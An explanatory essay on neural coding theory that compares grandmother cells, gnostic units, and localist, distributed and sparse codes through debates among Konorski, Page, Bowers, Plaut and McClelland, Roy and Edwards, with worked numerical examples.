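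Konorski thought gnostic units could represent individual faces, and wrote that a recognisable sketch activates "gnostic units representing that face". In his account, units represent particular objects and fields represent categories of perceptions, a distinction he repeated in 1970. This gives some support to Scientific American's *One Person, One Neuron?*, which explains gnostic neurons with the examples of a person's boss, wife or grandmother.

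But Konorski also proposed gnostic units for letters and words, not only for individuals, and a unit for the letter A has to respond to many different printed As. His unit for Ada's face is also not quite a unit for Ada, because her voice has its own units in an auditory field. The two sets become connected when her grandson sees and hears her at the same time. Gross notes that the original grandmother cell was multimodal, meaning it responded to more than one sense, so he slightly overstates the similarity when he calls gnostic units and grandmother cells "virtually identical".

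Konorski coined the name "gnostic unit" and distinguished units from fields. Coltheart distinguished gnostic units, which respond to categories, from grandmother cells, which respond to individuals. Gross's summary may have encouraged people to attribute the category sense to Konorski, because it describes neurons sensitive to faces, hands and locations, which closely matches Konorski's list of fields.

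Coltheart's usage preserves a practical distinction that is lost when cells for a category and cells for an individual are both called "grandmother cells". A mouse could use Roy's nest cells to find something to sleep in, but a cell that fires equally for every nest could not help it identify its own.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a neuron in Ada's grandson fires for Ada, his mother and his brother, but not for strangers. It might respond to relatives, to familiar people or to a nose that runs in the family. An experimenter could help separate these possibilities by testing the neuron with an adopted cousin who looks nothing like the others, a neighbour the grandson has known for years and a stranger with the same nose. If the neuron fires for the cousin but not for the other two, it is probably a gnostic unit for his family. The family is small enough for the experimenter to test every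 member.

The neuron might instead fire only for a photograph of the whole family. Konorski thought people cannot perceive two faces at once unless the faces form a familiar group, which suggests such a group could be a single percept with its own units. But on Coltheart's definition, this neuron would not be a gnostic unit for family members, because it does not respond to them separately.

If a child has only ever met one dog, Rex, a neuron that fires for Rex could be a grandmother cell for Rex or a gnostic unit for dogs. Showing the child a second dog tests this, but the child may also learn from seeing it, so the first few responses matter most. If the neuron fires equally for both dogs, Konorski's account would treat it as a unit for what they have in common, even though its response never changed. The child could later form a separate unit for Rex.

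The neuron that fired for Jennifer Aniston also responded, in a session the next day, to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. If the category is "women in the main cast", the neuron should also respond to Courteney Cox. If it doesn't, an experimenter could narrow the category to "blonde women in the main cast", but the same results can't test a category revised to fit them. The experimenter needs to name the category before trying new pictures.

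On Konorski's account, seeing two people together can connect their gnostic units. A unit for Aniston might therefore fire for Kudrow because seeing Kudrow brings Aniston to mind, not because the unit represents a category that includes both. If so, the unit might also fire for someone the patient associates with Aniston from outside the series, even though neither version of the category would include that person.

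## Localist codes: a dedicated unit for each member of a set

"Grandmother cell" and "gnostic unit" name single units, whereas "localist" describes a whole code for a specified set of things, such as faces or words. A recording from one neuron therefore cannot show that a code is localist.

### The definitions

In 1986, Hinton and colleagues defined a local code as one that uses one computing element for each entity, a relation that Plaut and McClelland call one-to-one. Read strictly, this definition rules out duplicate units for the same entity, and it includes nothing about weaker responses to similar entities.

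Mike Page, a psychologist who defends localist models, gave a less strict definition in *Connectionist modelling in psychology* (2000) and repeated it almost unchanged in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning* (2017). A model is localist for a type of entity if every familiar example of that type has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. The unit can be a cell, an assembly of cells or a narrow column of cortex. A localist model may also contain distributed representations, because having local ones is enough to make it localist.

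The entities must also be of the type that the theory is about. Page gives the example of a network that learns to map a word's sound to its meaning. Its input units may each stand for one phoneme, or speech sound, but training doesn't usually produce units for particular words in the layer between input and output. Both sides call such a network distributed because the theory is about words.

We can write the definition for faces as follows, where *r*ᵤ(*f*) is the response of unit *u* to face *f*:

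for every familiar face *f* there is a unit *u* such that *r*ᵤ(*f*) > *r*ᵤ(*g*) for every other familiar face *g*

Suppose someone knows 5,000 faces. An experimenter who finds a cell that responds to Ada more than to the other 4,999 has confirmed only one of the 5,000 dedicated cells that the definition requires. Showing that the code is not localist is also difficult, because failing to find a cell for Beth proves little unless the experimenter has recorded from every cell that could be hers. Page accepts this and says a definite answer would probably require recording from most of the relevant cells while showing most of the relevant stimuli, which he considers unrealistic. Testing an artificial network is much easier, and the designer may even assign the units, as in the output layer of an image classifier.

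The definition also means that a localist code for 5,000 faces needs at least 5,000 units, because each unit can respond most strongly to only one face.

### Letters and words in one model

The standard example is the *interactive activation model* of reading. McClelland and Rumelhart designed it to explain why people see letters better in words (*An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, 1981). In a 1969 experiment by Reicher, people saw a brief display and then chose which of two letters had appeared in one position. They chose more accurately when the letter had been part of a word than when it had appeared alone or in an unpronounceable string. They couldn't have guessed the letter from the rest of the word, because both choices made a word, as *t* and *d* both do before "ime".

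The model has three levels. The lowest has units for the strokes that make up letters. The next has a unit for each letter in each of four positions, or 104 units for the English alphabet, and the highest has a unit for each known four-letter word. A letter unit excites the units for words that have that letter in that position and inhibits the other word units. Word units inhibit one another, because only one word can be in one place at a time. They also excite the units for their own letters, which is why letters are easier to recognize in words.

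The net input to a unit is

*n* = Σ*αe* − Σ*γi*

where each *e* is the activity of a unit that excites it, each *i* is the activity of a unit that inhibits it, and *α* and *γ* are the weights of the connections. Suppose that all the weights from letters to words are 0.25 and that the reader sees BLUR, so that its four letter units each have an activity of 1. The word unit for "blur" receives 4 × 0.25 = 1. The unit for "blue" receives 0.75 from the three letters it shares with "blur" and loses 0.25 because of the *r*, so its net input is 0.5.

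Competition then widens the gap. If the unit for "blur" has reached an activity of 0.8 and the unit for "blue" 0.4, and word units inhibit each other with a weight of 0.5, their net inputs become 0.8 and 0.1. The second unit still counts as the unit for "blue" because it would respond more strongly to BLUE. But an experimenter who recorded only this unit and tested it with BLUR, TIME and TREE would see it respond only to BLUR, and might well call it a unit for "blur".

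Whether each level is localist depends on the set of entities.

| Level | For letters | For words |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke units | Distributed | Distributed |
| Letter units | Localist | Distributed |
| Word units | Distributed | Localist |

The letter level could not be localist for words, because English has far more four-letter words than the level's 104 units. The word level is distributed for letters, because an initial *t* on its own partly activates the unit for every word that begins with *t*.

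Bowers disputes the entry for letter units and words. He argues that if the letter level really represented words, its patterns should support the same functions as the word units. Plaut and McClelland reply that different levels need not do the same job. The retina contains all the information needed to recognise an object, but it can't recognise the object by itself. They think Bowers is asking where the model stores its *knowledge* of words, which is in the connections of the word units. Without the unit for "time", the model no longer treats "time" as a word, even though its letter units work as before. The distinction is useful, but the 1986 definition is about activity, and by that definition the letter level is distributed for words.

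The model can also process strings that have no word unit. People see the letters in a pronounceable non-word such as MAVE better than single letters. In the model, MAVE partly activates the units for similar words, such as "have", "gave" and "save", and these units strengthen the activity of the units for the letters they share with MAVE. The word level is therefore localist for known words, but its response to MAVE is a pattern across several units. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, argue that a population of neurons should be able to produce local codes for some stimuli and distributed codes for others. Page's definition allows for both because it covers only familiar examples.

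### Choosing the set

Plaut and McClelland think the hardest problem for localists is saying which things get a unit. They imagine a piece of toast that Bowers ate for breakfast on 28 February 2009. He had never seen that slice before, so he couldn't have had a unit for it, but he still recognised it as toast. A localist theory therefore needs units for classes of things, just as the unit for "time" stands for every printed instance of the word.

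It is unclear how narrow these classes should be. Toast, for example, varies in its bread, browning and spread. Plaut and McClelland argue that however finely a theorist divides toast into kinds, some further difference within a kind will matter in some situations, and the unit for that kind will respond the same way regardless.

A localist could instead propose that Bowers has a unit for every slice he has ever seen, and that all of these units help him recognise the next one. Plaut and McClelland object that this is no longer a localist theory, because his knowledge of how to recognise the new slice is spread over the units for many old ones. By Page's definition, the code would be localist for the old slices if Bowers still knew them individually, but not for the new one.

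The toast argument is a serious objection to the view that the brain has a dedicated unit for everything a person can tell apart. It is a weaker objection to Page, who argues only that models should include localist units for certain classes, such as words in a model of speech recognition. A unit for toast and a unit for burnt things could together identify burnt toast, without a separate unit for it.

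But Page has to name the class before looking at the units. Otherwise, someone could record from almost any population, list what each unit responds to most, and call the population localist for the things on that list.

### Two small codes

Three units give these responses to three familiar faces.

| Graded code | Face A | Face B | Face C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
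| Unit 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

All three units respond at least slightly to every face. The code is still localist, because unit 1 responds most to A, unit 2 to B and unit 3 to C. The system can therefore identify the face by finding the most active unit. If A and B look alike, that would explain the responses of 0.6.

Two cells that are either on or off can also tell the faces apart.

| On-off code | Face A | Face B | Face C |
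|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If cell 1 is on, the face could be A or B, and only the activity of cell 2 distinguishes them. The code is not localist because neither cell is dedicated to one face. A localist code for three faces would need at least three cells.

Counting active units is misleading for both codes. The graded code looks distributed because every face activates all three of its units, while the on-off code can look localist because A and C each activate only one cell. Page makes a similar point on a larger scale with a simulated localist network for 110 faces.

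Losing a unit affects one face in the graded code and all three in the on-off code. If the graded code loses unit 1, face A produces 0.6 in unit 2 and 0.1 in unit 3, so the system mistakes A for B, but it still recognises B and C. If the on-off code loses cell 1, B and C produce the same response, and A produces none, so the system can't tell A from an empty screen. Spare copies of the units would protect either code.

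### Ties

Page's phrase "responds maximally" is ambiguous when a unit responds equally to two things. Cell 1 reaches its highest activity for both A and B. If a unit only has to reach its own maximum, then cell 1 is the unit for both A and B, cell 2 is the unit for C, and the on-off code counts as localist. The letter level of the reading model would also count as localist for words, since "time" can fully activate four letter units.

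Page can't have meant this, because he adds that the maximal response must indicate that the system has detected that specific face. Cell 1's maximal response can't indicate that, because its response to B is identical. The ">" in the formula above excludes ties for the same reason.

Elsewhere in the 2017 paper, Page sets a different requirement, that the cell for a stimulus must be more active than *other cells* when that stimulus appears. Suppose one cell fires 10 times a second for Ada and 8 times for Beth, and another fires twice for Ada and 5 times for Beth. Each woman has a cell that responds more to her than to the other woman. But when Beth appears, Ada's cell is more active than Beth's, so a system that relied on the most active cell would mistake Beth for Ada. It could avoid the mistake by measuring each cell's firing rate as a percentage of its own maximum, since Ada's cell would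 then be at 80% and Beth's at 100%. The comparison between cells also has to ignore spare copies, which would otherwise tie with each other.

Near ties are harder to deal with. Suppose the responses of cells 1 and 2 to face B fall from 1 to 0.99, and we add a third cell that responds at 0.51 to B and 0.50 to A and C. Each face now has a cell that responds more to it than to the other two, so the formula classifies the code as localist. But cells 1 and 2 still provide nearly all the information that distinguishes the faces, and in a noisy brain the third cell's slight preference for B would be almost useless.

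Page rules out such cases by requiring that the cell's advantage be detectable and important to how the system works. This is reasonable, but whether a difference is detectable depends on how noisy the cells are and how much time the system has to detect it. Page wanted a definition that would make "semi-localist" as meaningless as "semi-pregnant", and a requirement that comes in degrees doesn't achieve that.

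Other researchers have raised related objections. *Some counter-examples to Page's notion of "localist"* (2000) argues that the definition's vague terms let in counterexamples, so the definition doesn't draw a principled distinction. According to *A population code with added grandmothers?* (2000), Page's code is a population code in which an occasional element fires maximally, and it can't be distinguished from sparse population coding in a useful or testable way. *Local versus distributed* (2004) recommends a better set of categories because "local" and "distributed" are easy to misinterpret.

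The objections show that the boundary is vague, but some cases are clear. The unit for "time" responds to TIME far more than to any word that shares few of its letters. Every other word in the model also has such a unit, but the on-off code has no comparable units.

### Which notions include which

Coltheart claims that not every local representation is a grandmother cell. This follows from his definition of a gnostic unit, since a unit for all cars is local but does not stand for any one car. Units for letters, phonemes and words are also local, but they are neither grandmother cells nor gnostic units.

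| A unit for | Local representation? | Grandmother cell? | Gnostic unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | No |
| Old women | Yes | No | Yes |
| The phoneme /t/ | Yes | No | No |
| The word "time" | Yes | No | No, on most readings |

A phoneme is a sound, not a physical object, so a unit for /t/ fits neither of Coltheart's definitions. Words are less clear. A printed word is a mark on paper, so someone could call the unit for "time" a gnostic unit for marks of a certain shape. That description would not fit if the unit also responded to the spoken word. The distinction depends on Coltheart's terms, since Konorski proposed gnostic units for letters and words.

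A population of gnostic units can be a distributed code for individuals. Suppose that cell 1 of the on-off code fires for old women and cell 2 fires for people with a mole on the cheek. Face A could then be Beth, B could be Ada, and C could be the young man with a mole. Each cell locally represents its category, and together the two cells distinguish three people, none of whom has a dedicated cell. Whether the cells are "local or distributed" therefore depends on whether they are treated as a code for categories or for individuals. Roy would ask instead whether each cell's activity has a meaning by itself.

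A single grandmother cell also doesn't make the whole population localist. For example, we could add a third cell, which fires only for A, to the original on-off code.

| | Face A | Face B | Face C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cell 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Cell 3 meets the strictest definition of a grandmother cell, but the code is not localist for the three faces because neither B nor C has its own cell. The graded code is localist, although none of its units responds to only one face.

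Recording from cell 3 would not show that the brain has a cell for every familiar face, because A may be unusual. If the viewer sees A every day and sees B and C twice a year, A may have acquired a dedicated cell through repetition. A fairer test would choose faces at random from everyone the viewer can recognise, including people they seldom meet.

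## Responding to something and representing it

In the reading model, the unit for "blue" also responds to BLUR, but it still stands only for "blue". Bowers relied on this difference between responding and representing in his 2009 defence of grandmother cells. In a passage that Plaut and McClelland quote, he argued that the critical question is "whether the neuron codes for more than one thing", not how many things it responds to. A neuron that fires 20 times a second for Ada and 9 times for Beth responds to both women, but on Bowers's view it may still code only for Ada.

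### What "codes for" could mean

Nearly every selective neuron responds weakly to something else, so the idea of grandmother cells is tenable only if responding to something differs from representing it. Plaut and McClelland complain that Bowers never defines "codes for". The closest he comes is a sentence from the same article that Roy quotes, in which a localist unit stands for a single familiar thing and "does not directly contribute" to representing others.

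A lot depends on what "directly" means. In the reading model, the units for "have", "gave" and "save" help the model perceive MAVE, a string that none of them stands for. Bowers could answer that this help is indirect, because it goes through the letter units, or that MAVE is not a familiar thing. Both answers are reasonable, but neither follows from how strongly the unit for "have" responds.

Bowers, Martin and Gale later stated the hypothesis in terms of how the brain uses a neuron's firing. Their paper, *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, describes neurons finely tuned to specific objects or faces "for the sake of identification". On this reading, a neuron codes for Ada if the brain uses its firing to identify Ada and not to identify Beth. To test this, an experimenter has to find out what other neurons do with the signal, as well as which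 pictures make the neuron fire.

### Activity and knowledge

Plaut and McClelland think that Bowers's claim makes most sense as a claim about where a system stores its knowledge. A stimulus produces activity, which fades when the stimulus goes. The system's knowledge determines which activity the stimulus will produce, and in a network this knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections. Knowledge about one thing may depend on the connections of a single unit or of many.

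They argue that Bowers conflates activity with knowledge, for instance when he writes that distributed networks code knowledge as "a pattern of activation". In those networks, the pattern is the system's current interpretation of its input, and the knowledge is in the weights. Most researchers, including Page, use "localist" and "distributed" to describe activity, so Bowers would be using the same words to make a different claim.

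The reading model combines widespread activity with local knowledge. TIME activates stroke units, four letter units and several word units, including those for "lime" and "tame", which each share three letters with it. The table shows what three word units receive when the input is TIME, again assuming that each active letter unit adds 0.25 to the units for words that have that letter in that position and subtracts 0.25 from the other word units.

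| | "time" | "lime" | "tame" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Without the unit for "time" | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Without the unit for initial *t* | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Removing the unit for "time" leaves every other unit working, but no other word unit has excitatory connections from all four letters. The model therefore processes TIME as it does MAVE, as a string that partly matches several words. It no longer represents the word, even though many of the units that responded to it remain.

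Removing the unit for initial *t* leaves the model unable to distinguish TIME from LIME, or TALE from SALE, by the input to its word units. Recognising "time" depends on both the letter unit and the word unit, but only the word unit's connections are specific to "time".

Knowledge can also be distributed. Suppose a network has four input units for faces and two output units for names, and every unit takes the value 1 or −1. Ada's face is (1, 1, 1, 1) and her name is (1, 1). Beth's face is (1, 1, −1, −1) and her name is (1, −1). For each woman, learning adds to each connection a quarter of the product of the values of the two units it joins.

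| Connection | Change for Ada | Change for Beth | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Input 3 to output 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Input 3 to output 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Inputs 2 and 4 have the same weights as inputs 1 and 3. The network produces the right name for both women, but every weight is the sum of what it learned about each woman. If it loses input 4, the outputs become (1, 0.5) for Ada and (1, −0.5) for Beth. Both names are weaker but still different. Removing output 2 instead would make the names identical. No single removal erases one woman's name and leaves the other's intact.

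In comments for the Medical Xpress article *Do brain cells need to be connected to have meaning?* (2012), McClelland describes what someone learns from an experience as a set of adjustments to the connections among neurons that also help represent many other things.

The distinction weakens the evidence for grandmother cells because Bowers cites selective responses as evidence, and an electrode records activity rather than connections. In the monkey study, one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face. Plaut and McClelland anticipate the localist reply that the other 849 code for faces the experimenters didn't show. But the selective neuron might also have responded to some of those faces.

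### A slice of toast

Bowers's claim also depends on what counts as "one thing". Plaut and McClelland give the example of a slice of toast that Bowers recognised although he had never seen it before. A localist could propose a single unit for toast in general, but it would not distinguish between slices, whose differences sometimes matter. If there were instead a unit for every slice, the knowledge needed to recognise a new one would be spread over many units.

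A localist can instead represent burnt toast by combining units for classes, such as one for toast and one for burnt things. Burnt toast then has a distributed representation by the 1986 definition, as Plaut and McClelland could point out, but a localist can accept this. The reading model likewise has local representations of letters that together form distributed representations of words.

In 2012, McClelland gave a second version of the argument. He imagined a new kind of bread, baked in thin sheets with sesame and cardamom seeds. He would have a good idea of its taste and smell before trying it, because he knew other breads, the seeds and other foods in thin sheets. He presumably had no unit for this bread and put together his understanding of it from what he already knew. If so, he asked, why think that even a very familiar concept has its own neuron?

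This last inference is weak, because the brain may handle familiar things differently from new ones. In the reading model, for example, "have" has its own unit, but MAVE depends on several. Konorski's patient could read known words but not invented ones, which suggests that people may also handle the two differently, but doesn't show that known words have single units.

McClelland's question about people is harder to answer. We know each person in different roles and at different ages, and he asks whether each of these phases has its own representation. Ada's grandson may know her as an old woman and the bride in a photograph. A single unit for Ada can't distinguish the bride from the old woman, and separate units don't explain how he knows that they are the same person. Roy's *Response to Plaut and McClelland in the Phys.org story* says only that this needs more research. A localist could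 combine a unit for Ada with units for youth and weddings, but then Ada the bride would have a distributed representation.

Plaut and McClelland's solution is to let patterns overlap, so the theorist doesn't have to decide how many kinds of toast there are. Suppose white toast activates units 1, 2 and 3, and rye toast activates units 1, 2 and 4. Much of what a person learns about one will carry over to the other. If rye then makes the person ill, the difference becomes important, and learning might change the rye pattern to units 1, 4 and 5, which shares only unit 1 with white toast.

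This is more flexible than a fixed list of classes. But the example assumes the right change in overlap, which a working model has to learn. Plaut and McClelland concede that current distributed theories also have difficulty explaining both the neural and the behavioural data.

### Bowers's reply

In *More on grandmother cells and the biological implausibility of PDP models of cognition* (2010), Bowers replied that his theory requires only that single neurons code for "an equivalent class of familiar things". It requires a unit for a particular tulip only if McClelland can identify that tulip.

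This answers part of the toast argument, since a general tulip unit can respond to a tulip seen for the first time. It is less clear what Bowers means by "identify". If one tulip in a vase has a torn petal, McClelland can pick it out the first time he looks, before a unit for that tulip could have formed. To do so, he would need only a tulip unit and neurons that respond to torn edges. Bowers's condition is more plausible if "identify" means recognising the same tulip on another day.

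Bowers attributes the tulip's vivid appearance to neurons across the visual system, which raises a more serious problem. Together these neurons distinguish this tulip from others, and each may also help produce the appearance of other things, so by the 1986 definition they form a distributed representation of the tulip. If the general tulip unit is one of them, it contributes to representing this particular flower as well as tulips in general. That is hard to reconcile with Bowers's statement that a localist unit does not directly contribute to representing anything else.

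Bowers can avoid the conflict by limiting his theory to the identification of familiar people, words and kinds of object. The toast argument doesn't refute this narrower theory, which explains how McClelland knows he is looking at a tulip. But something else has to explain how he notices that it is wilting.

### A meaning of its own

*A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012) proposes a much broader criterion. A unit is localist if it has "meaning and interpretation" on its own, so that someone can interpret its activity without reading any other unit. It may respond to many things and have any number of copies. Roy treats grandmother cells as a special case of localist units.

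| Unit | Does it meet Roy's criterion? | Is it dedicated to one familiar thing? |
|---|---|---|
| A cell for edges at one angle | Yes | No, it responds to many objects |
| A letter unit for *t* | Yes | Yes for letters, no for words |
| A neuron for the Eiffel Tower and the Leaning Tower of Pisa | Yes | Only if the two form one class |
| A cell for one place in each of two rooms | Yes | No |

The edge cells alone are enough to make localist representation widespread. Roy cites a study in which 84% of neurons in one layer of ferret visual cortex were selective for the orientation of lines. In the Lifeboat Foundation discussion *Response to Plaut and McClelland in the story* (2012), he also accepts as localist cells that respond to combinations of place, smell and time, and cells whose meaning changes with context.

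The criterion seems to exclude almost no units. In the on-off code for three faces, cell 1 fires for faces A and B, and someone can interpret its firing as "A or B" without looking at cell 2. If a list counts as a meaning, almost any unit that responds more to some things than to others has a meaning of its own. The same code can then be distributed for faces under the 1986 definition and consist entirely of localist units under Roy's.

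Plaut similarly objects in Medical Xpress that the claim is "a bit vacuous" because Roy never explains what would count as evidence against it. Roy answers that he is using the standard definition, and that what "meaning" covers is limited by the contrast with distributed units, whose meaning depends on other units.

Such units are possible, so the criterion is not completely empty. Suppose two cells either both fire or both stay silent when Ada appears, while exactly one of them fires when Beth appears. Each time either person appears, one of the two possible patterns occurs at random.

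| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, half the time | 1 | 1 |
| Ada, half the time | 0 | 0 |
| Beth, half the time | 1 | 0 |
| Beth, half the time | 0 | 1 |

Each cell fires on half of Ada's appearances and half of Beth's, so recording one cell does not reveal which woman is present, but recording both always does. Neither cell has a stand-alone meaning, but most of the codes that researchers call distributed do not work like this. Roy's criterion excludes this unusual case but classes many units in ordinary distributed codes as localist. Evidence that localist cells in his sense are common is therefore not evidence that familiar people have dedicated cells.

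Roy's most striking evidence is an experiment by Cerf and colleagues in which patients controlled a picture through four of their neurons. Each neuron had responded selectively to one of four images. The patients saw two of the images superimposed and tried to strengthen one by thinking about it, while a computer adjusted the mixture every tenth of a second in response to the neurons' firing. They made the target fully visible in 596 of 864 trials. Roy compares the firing of the target's neuron to the patient saying "I am thinking about image A".

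The experiment shows that patients could influence these neurons by directing their thoughts. But the computer compared the firing of different neurons and only had to distinguish between images in the game. McClelland objects that a neuron can respond to one of four things without having that thing as its meaning.

### Meaning for the experimenter and meaning for the brain

A place cell fires when an animal is in a particular location. In another room, the same cell may fire in an unrelated location. McClelland argues that its firing can therefore be interpreted only in context. Roy replies that the cell's meaning may change with the context, as long as the interpreter doesn't have to read other cells.

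An experimenter can see which room the rat is in, but the rat's brain has to get that information from other neurons. In the Lifeboat Foundation discussion, a commenter called Shankar-K raises this difficulty by asking what would happen if the reading model's unit for *t* also responded to the smell of an orange. Someone who saw only that unit's activity could not tell whether it meant a letter or a smell.

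McClelland separates what a neuron means to an outside observer from what it means to the person whose brain it is in. The observer's interpretation depends on which stimuli are tested. Keiji Tanaka studied neurons in monkeys that other researchers had called "monkey paw detectors", and found that they generally responded even better to simplified shapes that didn't look like paws. McClelland argues that a neuron's meaning for the person depends on its connections to other neurons. A neuron that fires for Saddam Hussein helps bring his crimes to mind because it helps activate other neurons involved in representing them.

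Roy accepts that connections contain knowledge but claims that neurons hold additional knowledge because they integrate the signals. In the reading model, however, the unit for "time" only performs a fixed calculation on its incoming signals. Its activity makes the result available to other units, but the knowledge of which letters to combine is in its connections.

In Edwards's account, representation depends on what receives the signals. For example, the flashing lights of a neon sign advertising a drink represent the drink in one sense, but they function as a representation only when they reach someone in the street. Edwards calls a pattern of firing across many cells a *representation-as-origin*, and the pattern of signals that arrives at a receiving cell's dendrites, or input branches, a *representation-as-input*. The same information can therefore be distributed where it originates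 and local where it arrives.

One pattern of firing can give different groups of cells different inputs. Edwards imagines a million cells in the visual cortex, of which 73,456 are active. Perhaps 6,228 of these send branches to each cell in one group in the temporal lobe, and 18,992 to each cell in a group at the front of the brain. Neither group receives the whole pattern. A receiving cell can also use the absence of a signal from a silent cell connected to it.

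Edwards also imagines 100 cells that each recognise a different mammal. When a dog appears, each cell may receive signals about its legs, fur and muzzle together, but only the dog cell fires. The features have a distributed representation where those signals originate. The firing of the dog cell, with the silence of the other 99, then signals "dog" to the rest of the brain.

A local input in this sense doesn't require a localist code. The input may consist of signals on thousands of connections, and the receiving cell may respond to both Ada and a cup. The collection *Representation in the Brain* (2018) places Edwards's paper under the heading "Localist representation". That heading fits his emphasis on individual cells but not his view that patterns of firing are distributed.

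His account makes clear that Roy's criterion leaves out the receiver of the signal. In the two-cell code for Ada and Beth, a neuron can distinguish the women if it is connected to both cells, but not if it is connected to only one. In the food machine that Thomas and French imagine, nothing inside the machine receives the fifth output, so it represents the dish only to someone who sees the lamp.

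Edwards discusses only current signals, not the connections that store knowledge, so he doesn't answer Plaut and McClelland's question about where a system keeps what it knows. He also takes it as a brute fact that an input has meaning for the cell that receives it. That claim about experience is controversial, but the point about receivers doesn't depend on it. Two neurons could respond identically to every picture of Ada and still have different roles, if one sent signals to cells involved in saying her name and the other to cells involved in deciding whether to hug her.

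## Sparse codes and localist codes: what measurements can tell apart

Researchers often summarise a neuron's responses with a sparseness value, which depends on how unequal those responses are. This value doesn't measure which unit responds most to which thing, which a localist code depends on. A very sparse response can still easily be mistaken for evidence of a dedicated cell, and Rolls (2000) even defines a grandmother-cell representation as a "very sparse" code, because each neuron responds to only one object.

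### Two misleading units

Rolls's sparseness measure *a*, also called the *activity fraction*, is the square of a unit's mean response divided by the mean of its squared responses. It is 1 if the unit responds equally to everything, and 1/*n* if it responds to only one of *n* things. The formula works for both graded and on-off responses, and *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* applies it to the units of an artificial network.

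Suppose a unit fires 10 times a second for Ada and 8 times a second for each of four other people. Its mean response is 8.4, and the square of that is 70.56. The mean of its squared responses is (100 + 4 × 64)/5 = 71.2. Dividing the first result by the second gives an activity fraction, *a*, of 0.99, which is close to the maximum of 1 even though the unit responds most to one person. If each of the other four people has a similar unit, the code is localist for all five, and every unit has an activity fraction of 0.99.

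Suppose a unit fires 10 times a second for two unrelated things out of 100, such as Ada and a cup, and not at all for the rest. Its mean response is 0.2 and the mean of its squared responses is 2, so *a* is 0.04/2 = 0.02. The unit is very sparse, but it is not dedicated to either thing. A whole code can consist of such units. If the 100 things are arranged in a circle in random order, and each pair of neighbours has a unit that fires equally for both, then each thing activates its own unique pair of units. The code identifies all 100 things with 2% of its units active at a time, but no unit has a single best item.

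The reason *a* can't detect a localist code is clearer if we rewrite it as

*a* = *m*² / (*m*² + *v*)

where *m* is the mean of the unit's responses and *v* is their variance. Neither number depends on which picture produced which response. If all five units in the first example preferred Ada, each would still have an activity fraction of 0.99. But the other four people would have no unit of their own, and the system couldn't tell them apart.

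The value also depends on whether the experimenter subtracts the unit's resting rate. If the first unit fires 8 times a second when nobody is in view, its responses above that rate are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and *a* drops from 0.99 to 0.2, the lowest possible value for five things. Rolls reports a similar effect in 14 neurons that he and Tovee studied in a monkey's temporal cortex, using 23 faces and 45 other pictures. The average activity fraction was 0.65 with the raw firing rates and 0.33 after subtracting the resting rates. He used raw rates because those are what a receiving neuron gets. He adds that at least ten times as many neurons did not respond to any of the pictures, so the value for the whole population would be lower.

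Rolls also gives averages of 0.34 for neurons in the hippocampus and 0.81 for neurons in the amygdala. This doesn't necessarily mean that the hippocampus has the sparser code, because the first value comes from 64 locations in a room and the second from 24 tastes, temperatures and textures in the mouth. Some of the 24 may have been very similar.

*Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* reverses the scale by using (1 − *a*)/(1 − 1/*n*), which gives 0.01 for the first unit above and 0.99 for the second. This measure cannot detect a localist code either.

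A sparseness value also doesn't show whether different pictures activate different neurons. If each picture activates five neurons out of 100, the share of active neurons is 5% whether the five differ from picture to picture or are always the same. If they are always the same, their activity doesn't indicate which picture is on the screen.

Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, measured how similarly a population of neurons responded to different pictures. Their index is the average correlation between the responses, which is 0 if each picture activates a random set of neurons and 1 if every picture produces the same pattern. In recordings from several areas of monkey cortex, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. Some neurons fire more than others whatever the monkey sees, and a model in the same paper suggests that differences in resting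 rates account for much of the correlation.

### Dense, coarse and sparse coding

In 2009, Bowers divided distributed codes into three kinds. In *dense coding*, many units are active for each thing, and each unit responds to unrelated things. In *coarse coding*, many units are active, but each responds to things that are similar to one another. In *sparse coding*, few units are active, and each responds to unrelated things.

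According to Bowers, distributed theories assume dense coding in the ventral pathway, the part of the visual system that recognises objects. They allow sparse coding only in the hippocampus, and coarse coding, if at all, only in the areas that guide movement. Neurons in the ventral pathway with selective, easily interpreted responses would therefore be evidence against these theories.

Plaut and McClelland replace Bowers's three kinds of code with two dimensions. *Sparsity* is the share of neurons that an item activates, and *perplexity* is the degree to which the items that activate a neuron are unrelated to each other. Bowers's three kinds fill three corners of the resulting table.

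| | Each unit responds to related things | Each unit responds to unrelated things |
|---|---|---|
| Many active units | Coarse | Dense |
| Few active units | No name | Sparse |

A code can lie anywhere between these corners, and the two dimensions can vary separately. For example, few neurons in a rat's hippocampus are active at once, yet one of them may fire in unrelated places in two very similar environments.

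A localist code could belong in the unnamed corner if each person has a unit that also responds weakly to a few look-alikes. A distributed code in which each unit responds equally to several similar people could belong there too. The two dimensions describe a code better than sparseness alone, but they don't determine whether it is localist.

Plaut and McClelland also deny that dense coding is a core assumption of their approach, *parallel distributed processing* (PDP). A PDP network learns its own representations, and their sparsity depends partly on the task. If similar inputs need similar outputs, many units tend to be active, which helps the network generalise. If similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as when two people who look alike have different names, fewer units tend to be active, which reduces interference.

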